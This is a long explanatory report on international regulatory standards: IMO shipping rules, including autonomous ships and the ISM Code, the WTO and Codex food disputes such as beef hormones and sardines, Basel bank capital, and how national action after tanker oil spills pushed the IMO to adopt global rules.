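The IMO's older guidelines used a threshold of about $3 million, so this system would pass. If it prevented only 0.03 deaths per ship, the cost per death averted would be $5 million and it would fail. The result here depends on the estimate of deaths averted, which is usually the least reliable number in the calculation because serious accidents are rare.

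Governments and observer organizations can submit their own assessments to the IMO, so opponents of a rule can answer one set of estimates with another. Codex relies instead on one expert committee for each type of residue.

The IMO has also considered building goal-based standards on this kind of calculation. While preparing the hull standards, it set up a separate group to work out the level of safety its existing rules implied and to develop a risk model, MarineLink reported. A goal could then be a number, such as a maximum yearly risk of death for a crew member, rather than the word "safe". The 2010 hull standards rely on engineering requirements instead.

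### Ships without crews

The newest goal-based instrument is the MASS Code of May 2026, a voluntary code for autonomous ships. Few crewless ships are in service and their technology is still changing, so detailed rules might soon be out of date. The code applies to cargo ships, which must also comply with SOLAS. Its first two parts are prescriptive, and the third sets goals for the ship's functions. The code keeps a human master responsible for the ship at all times, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026), though the master may be ashore.

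The code is looser about people who operate ships from remote control centres. According to the IMO, a flag state "may" consider the existing training and watchkeeping standards for them, so two flag states could require very different qualifications for the same job. Governments plan to write training guidance while they gain experience with the voluntary code, and to set binding requirements later.

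The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, and it would enter into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036, the next date in the four-year cycle for SOLAS amendments. The working group kept 2030 as its target but accepted that it might have to revise the date. IMO committees began studying autonomous ships in 2018, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), so binding rules will have taken fourteen years even if the IMO keeps to its timetable.

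### Paperwork and practice

The ISM Code has been mandatory long enough to show how such rules work in practice. The fullest evidence is in IMO's *Study on the effectiveness and effective implementation of the International Safety Management (ISM) Code* (2024), which four outside experts wrote for the secretariat. They interviewed 30 people from companies, governments, auditing bodies and seafarers' organizations, surveyed crews, and analysed audit records, port inspections and 65 accident reports.

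The most common complaint is paperwork. In the survey, 27.5% of seafarers said there was too much, and one described a 29-page familiarization form. The question asked about problems, so it was bound to attract complaints, but every group in the interviews also said the Code had increased paperwork. Earlier research found a similar gap between offices and ships. At two tanker companies that Bhattacharya studied, managers called their safety systems robust, while seafarers said their own experience kept them safe. Vandeskog, who did fieldwork on eight ships over two and a half years, found that most of the seafarers viewed the system negatively and many felt it was an imposition.

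The accident reports suggest that adding procedures would often not help. The safety management system contributed to 53 of the 65 accidents. People had failed to follow written procedures in 26 cases, while a written procedure was missing in only 11. The sample contains only ships that had accidents, so it cannot show how many accidents good systems prevented. Yet a company interviewee said that after a near miss, managers have to show what they added to the system or the checklist.

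A safety management system is meant to improve as people report mistakes, but many seafarers are reluctant to report them because they fear blame and punishment. Some companies set a target of zero non-conformities. According to an interviewee from an auditing body, captains at such companies fight every finding, which defeats the purpose of the audit.

Defenders of the Code reply that it reaches the people who control the money. One company interviewee welcomed that someone finally audits the managers ashore, who influence safety more than anyone else. In a Finnish study by Lappalainen and colleagues, most participants disliked the bureaucracy but stressed benefits such as better cooperation between ship and office. Among 163 shipping companies in Greece, those that also held ISO quality-management certification applied the Code more effectively, though companies that volunteer for an extra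 audit may already have been better run.

It is harder to say whether the Code has prevented accidents. Ship losses have fallen greatly since the 1990s, but ships and navigation equipment have also improved, and most studies of the Code's own effect are inconclusive.

### Auditors and their clients

Classification societies compete for the business of the companies they audit, and nearly all the groups interviewed saw a risk of a conflict of interest. A society may also have helped to develop the safety system it later audits. Audit records from 2019 to 2023 give some support to this concern. One society found non-conformities in about 9% of its audits and another in 45–50%, while most others found them in 20–30%. Some societies may have better-run clients, but a fivefold difference probably also reflects how thoroughly they audit.

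A company interviewee said some of the company's ships and offices had passed flag state audits with no findings, but port inspectors or an oil company then listed 20 findings within weeks. In 50 of the 65 accident reports, the panel's analysts thought an earlier inspection would or might have found the fault. They already knew about the accident, which makes a fault look easier to spot, and they marked 13 of the 50 only as "maybe" or "probably".

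Oil companies responded by creating their own scheme to assess the tankers they hire, partly because they did not trust ISM certificates. This is more persuasive evidence than the interviews because the companies spent money acting on their distrust. It also suggests that checks by customers could be a remedy, since a customer that fears an oil spill has good reason to look closely. But many other cargo owners do not check ships this way.

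Government auditors would not be a complete solution. One flag state in the study does all its own auditing, but an official from a large registry said the registry could never cover its fleet without the societies. Some flag states also have a commercial interest in keeping shipowners happy. The panel recommended that flag states supervise the societies more closely. It also wanted auditors to go on board, except in unusual circumstances, and to watch a drill while there.

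### Goals that are hard to enforce

An interviewee from an auditing body called the Code's lack of detail a "double-edged sword", because it lets a good company design a system that suits its ships and lets a poor one do very little. For example, the Code requires a ship to be "appropriately manned" for safe operation, but the principles it refers to are optional for flag states. Every group interviewed said that the minimum crews flag states approve are often too small. A company that hires enough people has higher costs than a rival that hires only the minimum. The panel also found signs that crews falsify their records of working hours and rest, as earlier studies had reported.

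Companies mostly oppose more detailed rules. They argue that the Code's main strength is making each company find and control its own risks, and that a list of requirements would weaken this duty. Companies have an obvious interest in flexible rules, but their argument is reasonable for risks that differ from ship to ship. It is weaker for crew numbers, where firmer limits would stop companies from undercutting one another.

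The panel recommended keeping the general goal but requiring companies to justify their crew numbers with a risk assessment. It also proposed objective criteria to help port inspectors recognize a ship with too few people. Other recommendations would change the Code itself, for example by adding a procedure for reporting breaches to the authorities.

Governments have started with the guidelines on applying the Code, which an IMO sub-committee began to revise in July 2026, with completion planned for 2028, according to ABS's *Brief* (2026). DNV's *IMO III 12* (2026) reports that the same meeting reviewed 59 more accident reports, and that poorly applied safety management systems were again among the recurring problems. ABS and DNV are classification societies, so the new guidelines will also affect how they audit their own clients.

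## Whether a standard is a floor or a ceiling for national rules

A government's freedom to set rules stricter than the international standard differs across the three bodies. A country that imports food can go beyond Codex, but may have to defend its rule at the WTO. In shipping, a state's freedom depends on whether it is acting as the ship's flag state, as a coastal state whose waters the ship passes through, or as the state whose port the ship visits. Bank supervisors can exceed Basel standards without permission, though their own banks usually object.

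### Food: a soft ceiling

Codex texts get their legal weight from the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (SPS Agreement), which took effect in 1995. It covers rules that can affect trade and that protect people, animals or plants from hazards such as pests, toxins and residues. Article 3.1 requires members to base their measures on international standards, which for food are those of Codex. Under Article 3.2, a measure that conforms to the standard is presumed lawful. Article 3.3 allows a stricter measure if it has a scientific justification, or if it follows from the level of protection the country has chosen under the rules of Article 5.

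Article 5 contains most of the conditions. The country must base its measure on a risk assessment. It must avoid arbitrary differences in how much risk it tolerates across products, and it may not restrict trade more than its chosen level of protection requires. If the evidence is insufficient, it may act provisionally, but it must then look for better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time.

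Under WTO law, Codex limits can act as a ceiling on how strict national rules are, but hardly ever as a floor. For example, the Codex limit for ractopamine in pork muscle is 10 micrograms per kilogram. An importing country that also sets 10 is presumed to comply. One that sets 2 must explain its reasons if an exporting country asks, and may have to produce a risk assessment if that country brings a case. One that sets 50 will probably face no challenge, because no exporter loses a sale.

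### The hormones dispute

American farmers give cattle growth hormones because treated animals gain weight faster on less feed. The European Union (then the European Communities) began restricting hormones in 1981, partly because a synthetic one had been used illegally in French veal. The full ban, which covered imported meat, applied from January 1989. The United States responded with 100% duties on $93 million of European goods, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute*. The SPS Agreement and the narrow Codex vote of 1995 gave the Americans a much better legal argument, and in 1996 the United States and Canada challenged the ban at the WTO.

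In 1997 a WTO panel ruled against the EU, holding that a national measure is "based on" a Codex standard only if it gives the same level of protection. This reading would have made Codex standards nearly compulsory. The WTO Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels, rejected it in January 1998. It reasoned that a measure must comply with a standard to conform to it, but can be based on the standard while adopting only some of its elements. It also would not assume that states had made voluntary Codex texts binding without saying so.

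The ruling left a country three options. It can copy the Codex standard and benefit from the presumption in its favour, build on parts of the standard without the presumption, or choose its own level of protection, which the Appellate Body called an autonomous right rather than an exception. A University of Reading account from the time stressed this recognition of a sovereign right. In all three cases, the complaining country must make an initial case before the defending country has to answer.

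The EU still lost, because even a country that chooses more protection needs a risk assessment that reasonably supports its measure. The Appellate Body interpreted this requirement fairly generously. A country may rely on another body's assessment or on a respected minority of scientists, and the risk need not reach any minimum size and can include the danger that farmers will misuse a drug. The Appellate Body also refused to adopt Codex's strict division between risk assessment and risk management, because the term "risk management" does not appear in the SPS Agreement.

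But the EU's evidence did not support its ban. The reports on hormone residues in meat, including JECFA's, had found the residues safe if farmers used the drugs properly. Other studies showed that the hormones could cause cancer, but they had not examined the small amounts left in treated beef. One expert at the hearing, Dr Lucier, estimated that such beef would give breast cancer to one woman in a million. The judges noted that this could mean up to 371 cases in the EU, apparently by applying the figure to men as well as women, but they gave the estimate little weight because it did not come from a study of those residues. There was almost no evidence on the sixth hormone, melengestrol acetate. The United States and Canada knew of assessments but declined to hand them over, saying they were proprietary.

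### The price of keeping the ban

The EU missed its deadline of May 1999 to comply, and the United States asked to retaliate against $202 million of trade a year. The EU put the damage at no more than $53 million. The arbitrators estimated what American exporters would have sold without the ban and subtracted what they could still sell with it, as set out in WTO's *European Communities* (1999):

- beef: 11,500 tonnes × 92% × $5,342 − $23.9 million = $32.7 million
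- offal: (53,503 tonnes × $1,689 − $1.8 million) × 95% = $84.1 million

The 92% is the American share of a low-tariff quota, and the 95% excludes offal that would have gone into pet food. The total was $116.8 million, nearly three-quarters of it for offal such as tongues and livers. Canada received permission for a further 11.3 million Canadian dollars, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS48*.

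From July 1999 the United States again imposed 100% duties on European foods. The list it could choose from included Roquefort cheese, truffles and mustard, whose makers had nothing to do with hormones. WTO retaliation normally works this way, by giving other exporters a reason to lobby their own government. It does not compensate the cattle farmers.

The EU still did not lift its hormone bans. In 2003, after commissioning new studies, it made the ban on one hormone permanent and the bans on the other five provisional, and announced that it now complied with WTO rules. The United States and Canada disagreed, and a 2008 WTO ruling allowed the United States to keep its duties and the EU to keep its bans.

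The two sides then negotiated over beef raised without hormones instead. Under a 2009 memorandum, the EU opened a duty-free quota for this beef, and the United States suspended its duties. The quota grew to 45,000 tonnes, but Australia, Uruguay and Argentina filled much of it. In 2016, three American meat industry groups asked for new tariff action, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2019). This led to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the European Union* (2019), which reserves a growing share of the quota for American beef, from 18,500 tonnes in the first year to 35,000 in the seventh. The settlement therefore reduces other countries' combined share from 26,500 tonnes to 10,000.

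The agreement only suspends the dispute. The United States may not retaliate while the agreement lasts, but if the two sides have not notified the WTO of a permanent solution by December 2030, either can terminate it. The EU has kept its ban throughout. The cost was modest for an economy of its size, but a small exporting country facing the same proportional loss of trade might well have given in.

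### Sardines and the missing consensus

The EU also reserved the name "sardines" for one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, found mainly in the eastern Atlantic and the Mediterranean. Peru sells a Pacific relative, *Sardinops sagax*. A Codex standard allowed that species and 19 others to carry a qualified name, such as "Peruvian sardines". Peru brought a case under the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, which covers labels.

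In 2002 the WTO Appellate Body rejected the EU's argument that only standards adopted by consensus should count. ISO's definition of a standard mentions consensus, and the negotiators of the trade agreement used a similar definition but left that word out, presumably on purpose. The question was partly hypothetical, since nothing in the record showed that the sardine standard had lacked consensus. The judges added that Codex could require consensus for its own purposes.

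FAO (2002) described Peru's case against the EU as resting on a duty of importers to justify rules stricter than Codex. The ruling was less favourable to exporters, because it required Peru to show that the Codex standard would serve the EU's aims, including protecting shoppers from confusion. Peru succeeded, and the EU changed its fish-labelling rule the following year, though it did not give way on hormones in meat.

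The sardines ruling strictly applies only to the agreement on technical barriers to trade. But the SPS Agreement does not require standards to be adopted by consensus either, and in the hormones case the judges treated the limits Codex adopted by a close vote in 1995 as international standards. A narrow majority at Codex can therefore put the minority's laws at legal risk, which gives governments a reason to fight over limits they could otherwise ignore. *Negotiating International Food Standards* (Veggeland and Borgen, 2005) argues that the link to the WTO made Codex negotiations more political.

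### The empty appeals court

WTO pressure on strict importers has weakened since December 2019, when the Appellate Body fell below the three members it needs to hear a case. The United States, which accuses the body of exceeding its powers, has repeatedly blocked new appointments (Law360, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). Panels still hear disputes, but the loser can stop a ruling from taking legal effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. The winner then cannot get permission to retaliate.

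A group of members including the EU, China, Canada and Japan has agreed to use arbitration for appeals in disputes with one another. The United States has stayed out, so this would not help in another hormones case. A general repair does not look close either. Trade β Blog's *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus* (2026) quotes Norway's ambassador, Petter Ølberg, answering "Yes" when asked whether WTO negotiations were stuck. Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) found many ideas in the reform talks later that month but poor prospects of agreement.

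Exporting countries can still demand explanations and complain in the WTO's SPS committee. Large ones can also threaten tariffs without any ruling. Small exporters such as Peru can't make a comparable threat, so they have probably lost the most from the breakdown.

### Ships: flag, coast and port

The rules for shipping come from the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982. It rarely mentions the IMO by name, but refers to "generally accepted" international rules and standards, which in practice are largely the IMO's. (The United States has not joined the convention but accepts most of its rules on navigation as customary law.)

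These rules are a floor for flag states. A state must give its pollution laws at least the same effect as the international rules, and it may set stricter rules for its own ships. Few states set much stricter ones, because an owner who dislikes the extra cost can register the ship elsewhere.

For coastal states, international shipping standards act as a ceiling. Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through the territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. A coastal state may not apply its own rules on the design, construction, crewing or equipment of these ships unless those rules give effect to the international ones. This is because a ship sailing from Rotterdam to Singapore passes many countries and cannot change its hull or crew for each of them.

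Coastal states have more freedom to regulate what a ship does while passing through their territorial sea. Denmark, for example, has banned ships from discharging wash water from exhaust-cleaning systems there. A captain can comply by switching to cleaner fuel, without modifying the ship. Beyond the territorial sea, up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, states' pollution rules for foreign ships must generally match the international ones. A state can ask the IMO to approve special measures for a vulnerable area, but these may not include the state's own design or crewing standards. States with ice-covered waters have more freedom in this zone, under an article that Canada sought for the Arctic.

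Port states have the most power, because a port lies in a country's internal waters and foreign ships have no general right to enter. A state may set stricter conditions of entry than the IMO's. If the conditions concern pollution, the state has to publicize them and inform the IMO. It does not have to produce a risk assessment or show that the IMO rule is inadequate. California requires ships calling at its ports to burn low-sulphur fuel within 24 nautical miles of the coast, but exempts ships that are only passing. The United States used the same power in 1990 to require double hulls on oil tankers.

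A state can sometimes use its ports to make up for its limited powers as a coastal state. In 2006 Australia made pilots compulsory in the Torres Strait, a shallow passage near the Great Barrier Reef. The United States and Singapore objected that this interfered with the right of transit. Australia replied that it would not stop a ship in the strait, but could prosecute if the ship later called at an Australian port. Such a threat works only if ships need to call at the state's ports, so a small island whose port few ships need would mostly drive them away by making it.

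### Banks: a floor that few like to leave

A national supervisor can require a CET1 ratio two percentage points above the Basel minimum without giving other countries a scientific justification, and the Basel Committee's peer reviews check only for rules that are too weak.

Competition is the main restraint on setting national capital rules above the Basel minimum. Shareholders usually expect a higher return than lenders do, so banks regard extra capital as expensive, and they warn that business will move to foreign rivals. In June 2025 the Swiss government proposed requiring UBS, the country's one remaining global bank, to back its foreign subsidiaries fully with capital, which would take about $26 billion more. UBS called the increase extreme. Since 2023 Britain's bank supervisor has had a secondary statutory objective of helping the economy's international competitiveness and growth.

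Some of this is lobbying, but business does move. Before the financial crisis, British supervisors set individual capital requirements for banks above the 8% minimum. *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) finds that when supervisors raised these requirements, the affected banks lent less. British branches of foreign banks, whose capital requirements were set by their home supervisors, lent more and offset about a third of the reduction, so the stricter country lost some of the effect it wanted.

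When a country sets stricter capital rules than others, foreign banks lending there can gain an advantage over its own banks. Basel III addresses this problem for the countercyclical buffer, which is extra capital that a country can require during a credit boom and that banks may run down later. Other members must apply the same buffer, up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, to their own banks' loans in that country. If Sweden sets a 2% buffer, a German bank must also hold 2% against its Swedish loans, so it gains no advantage over Swedish banks. Most other Basel requirements have no such arrangement.

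A regional law can also turn the Basel floor into a ceiling. When the EU was writing Basel III into law in 2012, the European Commission wanted uniform requirements across the single market. Britain and Sweden, which had very large banks for the size of their economies, insisted on being able to set higher ones. The compromise let member states add a buffer for systemic risk, but they needed the Commission's approval for a large one.

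### What countries do with Codex limits

Codex residue limits matter most to countries that have few of their own. Many smaller importers apply the Codex figure where national law sets no limit, but the large rich markets do not. The EU and Japan apply a default of 0.01 milligrams per kilogram where they have set no specific limit for a pesticide on a crop, and the United States treats any residue as unlawful unless it has set a limit or an exemption. A mango grower can therefore meet the Codex limit and still have a shipment refused, even though nobody in the importing country has judged the residue dangerous.

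*Protectionism Indices for Non-Tariff Measures* (Li and Beghin, 2014) offers a way to measure how far countries depart from Codex. Each national limit receives a score:

score = exp[(Codex limit − national limit) ÷ Codex limit].

If Codex allows 0.5 milligrams, a country that also allows 0.5 scores 1, one that allows 0.1 scores 2.2, and one that allows 1.0 scores 0.37. Averaging the scores gives a figure for a product or a whole country. Li and Beghin treat an average above 1 as a sign of protectionism. This assumes that Codex has found the right level, but the ractopamine assessments show that competent experts can disagree about what that level is.

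There is little evidence that harmonization has lowered strict countries' standards to Codex levels, as campaigners feared in the early 1990s. When the US General Accounting Office compared American and Codex pesticide limits in 1991, neither set was consistently stricter. The EU has kept its hormone ban, and both it and China still refuse meat containing ractopamine. In 2023 the EU decided to cut its limits for two insecticides to the lowest measurable level from March 2026, to protect bees in the countries that grow the crops. That aim goes well beyond consumer protection, the basis for Codex limits.

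Codex decisions sometimes help a government relax a rule. Taiwan had refused American beef containing ractopamine, but within weeks of the Codex vote in July 2012, its legislature accepted residues up to a limit. American pressure was a major reason for the change, but the government could now also cite an international standard. Strict rules that officials never proposed because they expected a WTO case are harder to count.

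Vogel argues in *Trading Up* (1995) that strict importers can also lead exporters to adopt stricter standards. In the United States, the meat companies Tyson and JBS stopped accepting pigs raised on ractopamine around 2019 because they wanted to sell more pork to China, which bans the drug. Adopting Codex's residue limits will also usually raise protection in a country that had no limits before, at least if it has laboratories to test the food.

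Limits stricter than the Codex standard can cost poor exporters money for little gain in health. *Saving Two in a Billion* (Otsuki, Wilson and Sewadeh, 2001) studied the EU's plan for tighter limits on aflatoxin, a poison from mould that grows on nuts and grain. It predicted that, compared with the Codex standard, the plan would cut African exports of nuts, grain and dried fruit to Europe by 64%, or $670 million, and prevent about 1.4 deaths per billion people a year. Xiong and Beghin (2012) later examined actual groundnut trade and found no significant effect from the EU limits. They suggest that African exporters had larger problems at home. The predicted loss was probably too large, at least for groundnuts, but it helps explain why poorer exporters often want importers to stay close to Codex.

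The burden on a government that wants to be stricter differs greatly between the three regimes:

| Who wants to be stricter | What it must prove | To whom | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Food importer** | That a risk assessment reasonably supports the rule | Exporting countries that ask; a WTO panel if one sues | Legal defence and possible retaliation, $116.8 million of trade a year in the US hormones case |
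| **Flag state** | Nothing | Nobody | Shipowners move to another register |
| **Coastal state** | For design and crewing rules, that they give effect to international ones; for special pollution measures, that the area needs them | Other states; the IMO for special areas | Diplomatic protests and legal disputes |
| **Port state** | Usually nothing, but it must publicize pollution rules | It informs the IMO | Ships may go to other ports |
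| **Bank supervisor** | Nothing under Basel; EU states may need approval for large buffers | Nobody, or the European Commission | Complaints from banks, and some lending moves to foreign rivals |

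## How national action after oil spills forced global shipping rules

A country with large ports can set conditions of entry that lead to new rules even for ships that never visit it. This has happened several times with oil tankers since 1967. A tanker spills oil near a rich country, the country's government threatens to close its ports to tankers that don't meet a new standard, and the IMO then adopts a similar global rule.

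### The Torrey Canyon and an American deadline

On 18 March 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran onto a reef off Cornwall carrying 119,328 tons of crude oil, according to i-law's *International Maritime Conventions Volume III*. The IMO held an extraordinary meeting within two months, MarineLink reported, but governments did not adopt the MARPOL convention until November 1973.

The U.S. Congress's *Ports and Waterways Safety Act of 1972* ordered the government to draft construction standards for tankers and submit them to international forums. If no agreement followed, the American standards would take effect by 1 January 1976, for foreign ships as well. Admiral Chester Bender, the head of the Coast Guard, was reluctant to use this power. He told a tanker conference that barring ships might not be consistent with America's demand for oil, according to Maritime Reporter's *The 18th Annual Tanker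 Conference* (1973).

MARPOL included construction standards, which the 1954 treaty it replaced did not. Crews often carried ballast water in empty oil tanks and later pumped it out with the residue. MARPOL required separate ballast tanks on new tankers of 70,000 deadweight tons (the weight a ship can carry) or more. The United States also wanted double bottoms on smaller new tankers, but the conference overwhelmingly rejected this. In the U.S. Coast Guard's *Proceedings of the Marine Safety Council* (1974), Benkert and Williams warned that if the United States imposed double bottoms on its own, it could handicap American ships, discourage other countries from ratifying MARPOL and lead them to write conflicting rules.

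### The accidents of 1976 and 1977

MARPOL was still not in force when several tankers had accidents in and near American waters in the winter of 1976–77. The best known, the Argo Merchant, spilled about 28,000 tonnes of oil off Massachusetts in December 1976.

In *Oil Pollution of the Oceans Message to the Congress*, Carter (1977) announced new rules for tankers over 20,000 deadweight tons that called at American ports, whatever their flag. New tankers would need double bottoms, and all tankers would need separate ballast tanks. Carter gave the industry five years to comply and asked for an international conference before the end of 1977.

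The conference met in February 1978 and again rejected double bottoms. It agreed that ballast tanks on new tankers should be placed to help protect the cargo in an accident, and it let existing ships use a tank-washing system instead of fitting separate ballast tanks. According to Resources' *An Oil Spill and Its Aftermath*, the United States then adopted standards very similar to the IMO's. Carter had obtained a global agreement within a year by giving up his most expensive demands.

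A month after the conference, the Amoco Cadiz ran aground in Brittany and lost 216,000 tons of crude and 4,000 tons of its own fuel in the largest tanker spill until then. The ship was four years old and met every international safety requirement. France moved the shipping lanes farther from its coast and required ships in trouble to notify its navy, but it did not threaten to close its ports to single-hull tankers. The IMO later tightened the rules on steering gear, which had failed on the Amoco Cadiz, but it did not require double hulls until fourteen years after the spill.

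### The Exxon Valdez and the double hull

The Exxon Valdez spilled about 37,000 tonnes of crude in Alaska in March 1989. Congress acted before the IMO. The Oil Pollution Act of August 1990 required new tankers entering American waters to have a double hull, a second steel skin around the cargo tanks. It also set dates from 1995 onwards for existing single-hull ships to convert or leave the American trade.

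Tanker owners had opposed double hulls. Oil & Gas Journal's *API CONFERENCE HIGHLIGHTS TANKER DESIGNS, SPILL PLANS* (1990) reported that members of their association, Intertanko, ranked double hulls in a survey as their least preferred way to reduce spills. But in March 1992 the IMO adopted its own double-hull rule in *Resolution MEPC.52(32)* (1992).

*Double Hull Update* (Popko and Shapiro, 1992) compared the two sets of rules. The American law covered tank vessels of any size. The IMO exempted new tankers under 600 deadweight tons and let those under 5,000 use a double bottom and small cargo tanks instead of a full double hull. Existing ships had to comply after 30 years' service under the IMO rule and after 20 to 45 years under the American one, depending on the ship. The American schedule was stricter for large, newer ships, but about 40 American tankers would have needed double hulls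 sooner under the IMO schedule.

The IMO also accepted the mid-deck tanker, which has double sides but no double bottom. A horizontal deck divides its cargo tanks, so the oil in the lower half presses on the bottom with less force than the sea outside. If the ship runs aground, water should flow in before much oil flows out. The United States objected that nobody had built such a ship. It reserved its position on the 1992 amendments, so they did not bind it.

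### The Erika and the Prestige

In December 1999 the Erika, a single-hull tanker, broke up off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. European officials worried that old tankers would come to Europe as American ports closed to them. In March 2000 the European Commission proposed an EU phase-out of single-hull tankers, modelled on the American one.

The IMO's environment committee agreed a draft that October and adopted it in April 2001. Its timetable would remove most single-hull tankers by 2015, according to IMO (2001). The European Commission accepted this schedule in place of its own "in the interest of harmonisation". Transport Canada described the post-Erika proposals as an attempt to bring the international rules closer to the American act, so Europe was helping to spread American law.

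The Prestige sank off north-western Spain in November 2002, after the 2001 timetable had taken effect, and spilled about 63,000 tonnes. It had loaded in Latvia, then outside the EU, and was bound for Asia. A ban covering only EU ports would not have stopped it, which gave the EU a strong reason to want a global rule.

According to Steamship Mutual's *Single Hull Tanker Phase Out* (2003), some people called for an immediate ban, and the fifteen EU states took their case to the IMO in April 2003. Without waiting for the result, the EU barred single-hull tankers carrying heavy oil from its ports starting in October 2003, and set end dates of 2005 for the oldest group of tankers and 2010 for the others.

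In December the IMO adopted the same end dates, as MarineLink's *IMO Adopts Accelerated Single-Hull Tanker Phase-Out* (2003) reported. The global rule had more exceptions. A flag state could let some ships continue until 2015 or their 25th year, whichever came first, if they passed a structural survey, according to IMO's *Construction Requirements for Oil Tankers*. But port states could refuse to admit these ships, so the EU did not have to accept the exception at its own ports. Many owners used the extra time or were slow to scrap their ships. IMO's *Contexte sur les pétroliers à double coque* gives an industry estimate that 820 single-hull tankers still existed in November 2009.

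| Accident | Oil spilled (tonnes) | National or EU step | IMO decision | Months from accident to IMO decision | Months from national or EU step to IMO decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Torrey Canyon, 1967** | About 119,000 | US law with a 1976 deadline, July 1972 | MARPOL, November 1973 | 79 | 15 |
| **Argo Merchant and others, 1976–77** | About 28,000 (Argo Merchant) | Carter's announcement, March 1977 | MARPOL Protocol, February 1978 | 14 | 11 |
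| **Exxon Valdez, 1989** | About 37,000 | Oil Pollution Act, August 1990 | Double-hull rule, March 1992 | 35 | 18 |
| **Erika, 1999** | About 20,000 | Commission proposal, March 2000 | Faster phase-out, April 2001 | 16 | 13 |
| **Prestige, 2002** | About 63,000 | Commission proposal, December 2002 | Still faster phase-out, December 2003 | 12 | 11 |

The delay after an accident varied from one year to more than six, but the IMO always acted within 18 months of the national or EU step. The size of the spill seems to have mattered much less. The largest spill, from the Amoco Cadiz, prompted no threat of unilateral hull rules and led to no new hull rule, which fits the pattern. Five cases are a small sample, though, and the Torrey Canyon is the weakest evidence because governments had planned the 1973 conference before Congress passed its law.

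### Why owners come to prefer a global rule

A tanker may carry oil to Texas one month and to Rotterdam or Yokohama the next. Once American ports require double hulls, an owner who orders a single-hull ship gives up one of the largest oil markets for the ship's lifetime, which also lowers its resale value. Most owners will therefore build to the American standard.

Those owners then bear the added cost of a double hull on every voyage, including those to ports that don't require one, where they compete with cheaper single-hull ships. A global rule removes that disadvantage and reduces the risk that other governments will write their own incompatible standards. Flag states have less reason to resist such a rule once most of their new ships comply anyway.

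Members of Intertanko, the tanker owners' association, ranked double hulls last in 1990. Oil & Gas Journal's *International Maritime Organization agrees to ban single-hull tankers by 2010* (2003) reported that the association called the IMO "the appropriate body" for international shipping law in 2003, when the EU was pressing ahead with its own rules. That statement supports the IMO as the forum rather than any particular hull, but it shows that owners had come to fear rules made outside the IMO most.

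### When the threat is credible

A country's market has to be large enough that shipowners cannot easily do without it. Mitchell (1993), in *Intentional Oil Pollution*, traces stronger oil rules to a change of leadership from Britain to the United States, which cared more about the problem and had far more power to influence other countries. Even the United States faced a limit because, as Bender saw, a country that depends on imported oil also hurts itself if it turns tankers away. A long phase-in makes the threat more credible, because owners have time to replace their ships and the oil keeps arriving.

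Visible harm persuades politicians to take the risk. Benkert and Williams cited an estimate of 1.37 million tons of oil a year from routine ship discharges and only 350,000 tons from accidental spills. Yet every national step in the table followed accidents that put oil on beaches or in coastal waters.

Port inspectors must also be able to check the rule. Anyone who boards a ship can see whether it has separate ballast tanks, but proving an illegal discharge requires evidence of how much oil the ship released far out at sea. Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* found that tanker owners complied far more often with equipment rules than with discharge limits, although both gave them strong financial reasons to cheat. The comparison is persuasive because both kinds of rule covered the same countries in the same period.

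### Objections

Unilateral action can leave the world with two sets of rules. MarineLink reported that the United States again reserved its position on the 2001 amendments, citing the mid-deck design and the different phase-out dates. An owner trading to America still had to check both timetables. This probably did little practical harm, because both sets of rules required double hulls on nearly all new tankers. A 1998 National Academies review found that the American act and the IMO rules had together made double hulls the industry standard.

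Politicians acting after a disaster may also choose a solution before engineers have compared the alternatives. The National Research Council published its study of 17 tanker designs seven months after the Oil Pollution Act became law. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *NRC* (1991), the council found that no design was best in every kind of accident, though double hulls were among the best value for money. Congress's choice of double hulls was therefore reasonable, but the Act gave the Coast Guard no power to approve a better design if someone invented one. The IMO rule did allow for alternatives.

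The costs also fall on people who had no say in the national law. Before the 2001 timetable, Japan's transport ministry expected the phase-out to create demand for an extra 30 million deadweight tons of new tankers in 2003 and 80 million later in the decade, with higher freight rates in the meantime, MarineLink reported. An analysis in Oil & Gas Journal's *Single-hull phaseout accelerated in IMO compromise* projected that owners would scrap over 41 million deadweight tons of very large tankers between 2006 and 2010. Countries that import oil by sea would pay part of the cost through higher freight rates, even if they had never asked for the change. Going through the IMO gave them some exceptions and a vote, which they did not have in Congress.

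### The EU's carbon price

Since January 2024 the EU has charged large ships for their carbon dioxide emissions through its emissions trading system. The charge applies to all emissions on voyages between EU ports and half of those on voyages between an EU port and a port outside the EU. The 2023 law also puts pressure on the IMO, because the Commission must consider charging for more than half if the IMO has not adopted a global carbon measure by 2028.

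More than three years after the EU passed that law, no global rule exists. After the IMO's December 2026 talks on its Net-Zero Framework, the earliest possible year for compliance was 2030, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026).

Shipowners have behaved much as they did over double hulls. Nine shipping associations urged governments to agree on global climate rules (Schuler, *Shipping Industry Presses for Global IMO Climate Deal*, 2026). After the talks failed, the International Chamber of Shipping repeated that an IMO measure must replace unilateral carbon prices, so that ships do not pay several times for the same emissions (Ship & Bunker, *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework*, 2026).

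But the EU carbon price puts less pressure on owners than a hull rule does. Suppose a ship emits 3,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide between Singapore and Rotterdam, and an allowance costs €80 a tonne (an invented price). The owner pays for half of that, or €120,000, and rivals with similar ships on the route pay about the same. If the ship next sails from Singapore to Los Angeles, the owner pays the EU nothing, whereas a double hull costs money on every route. The harm from one ship's emissions is also less visible than oil on a beach. Inspectors cannot judge emissions by looking at the ship, so they must rely on fuel records and verified reports.

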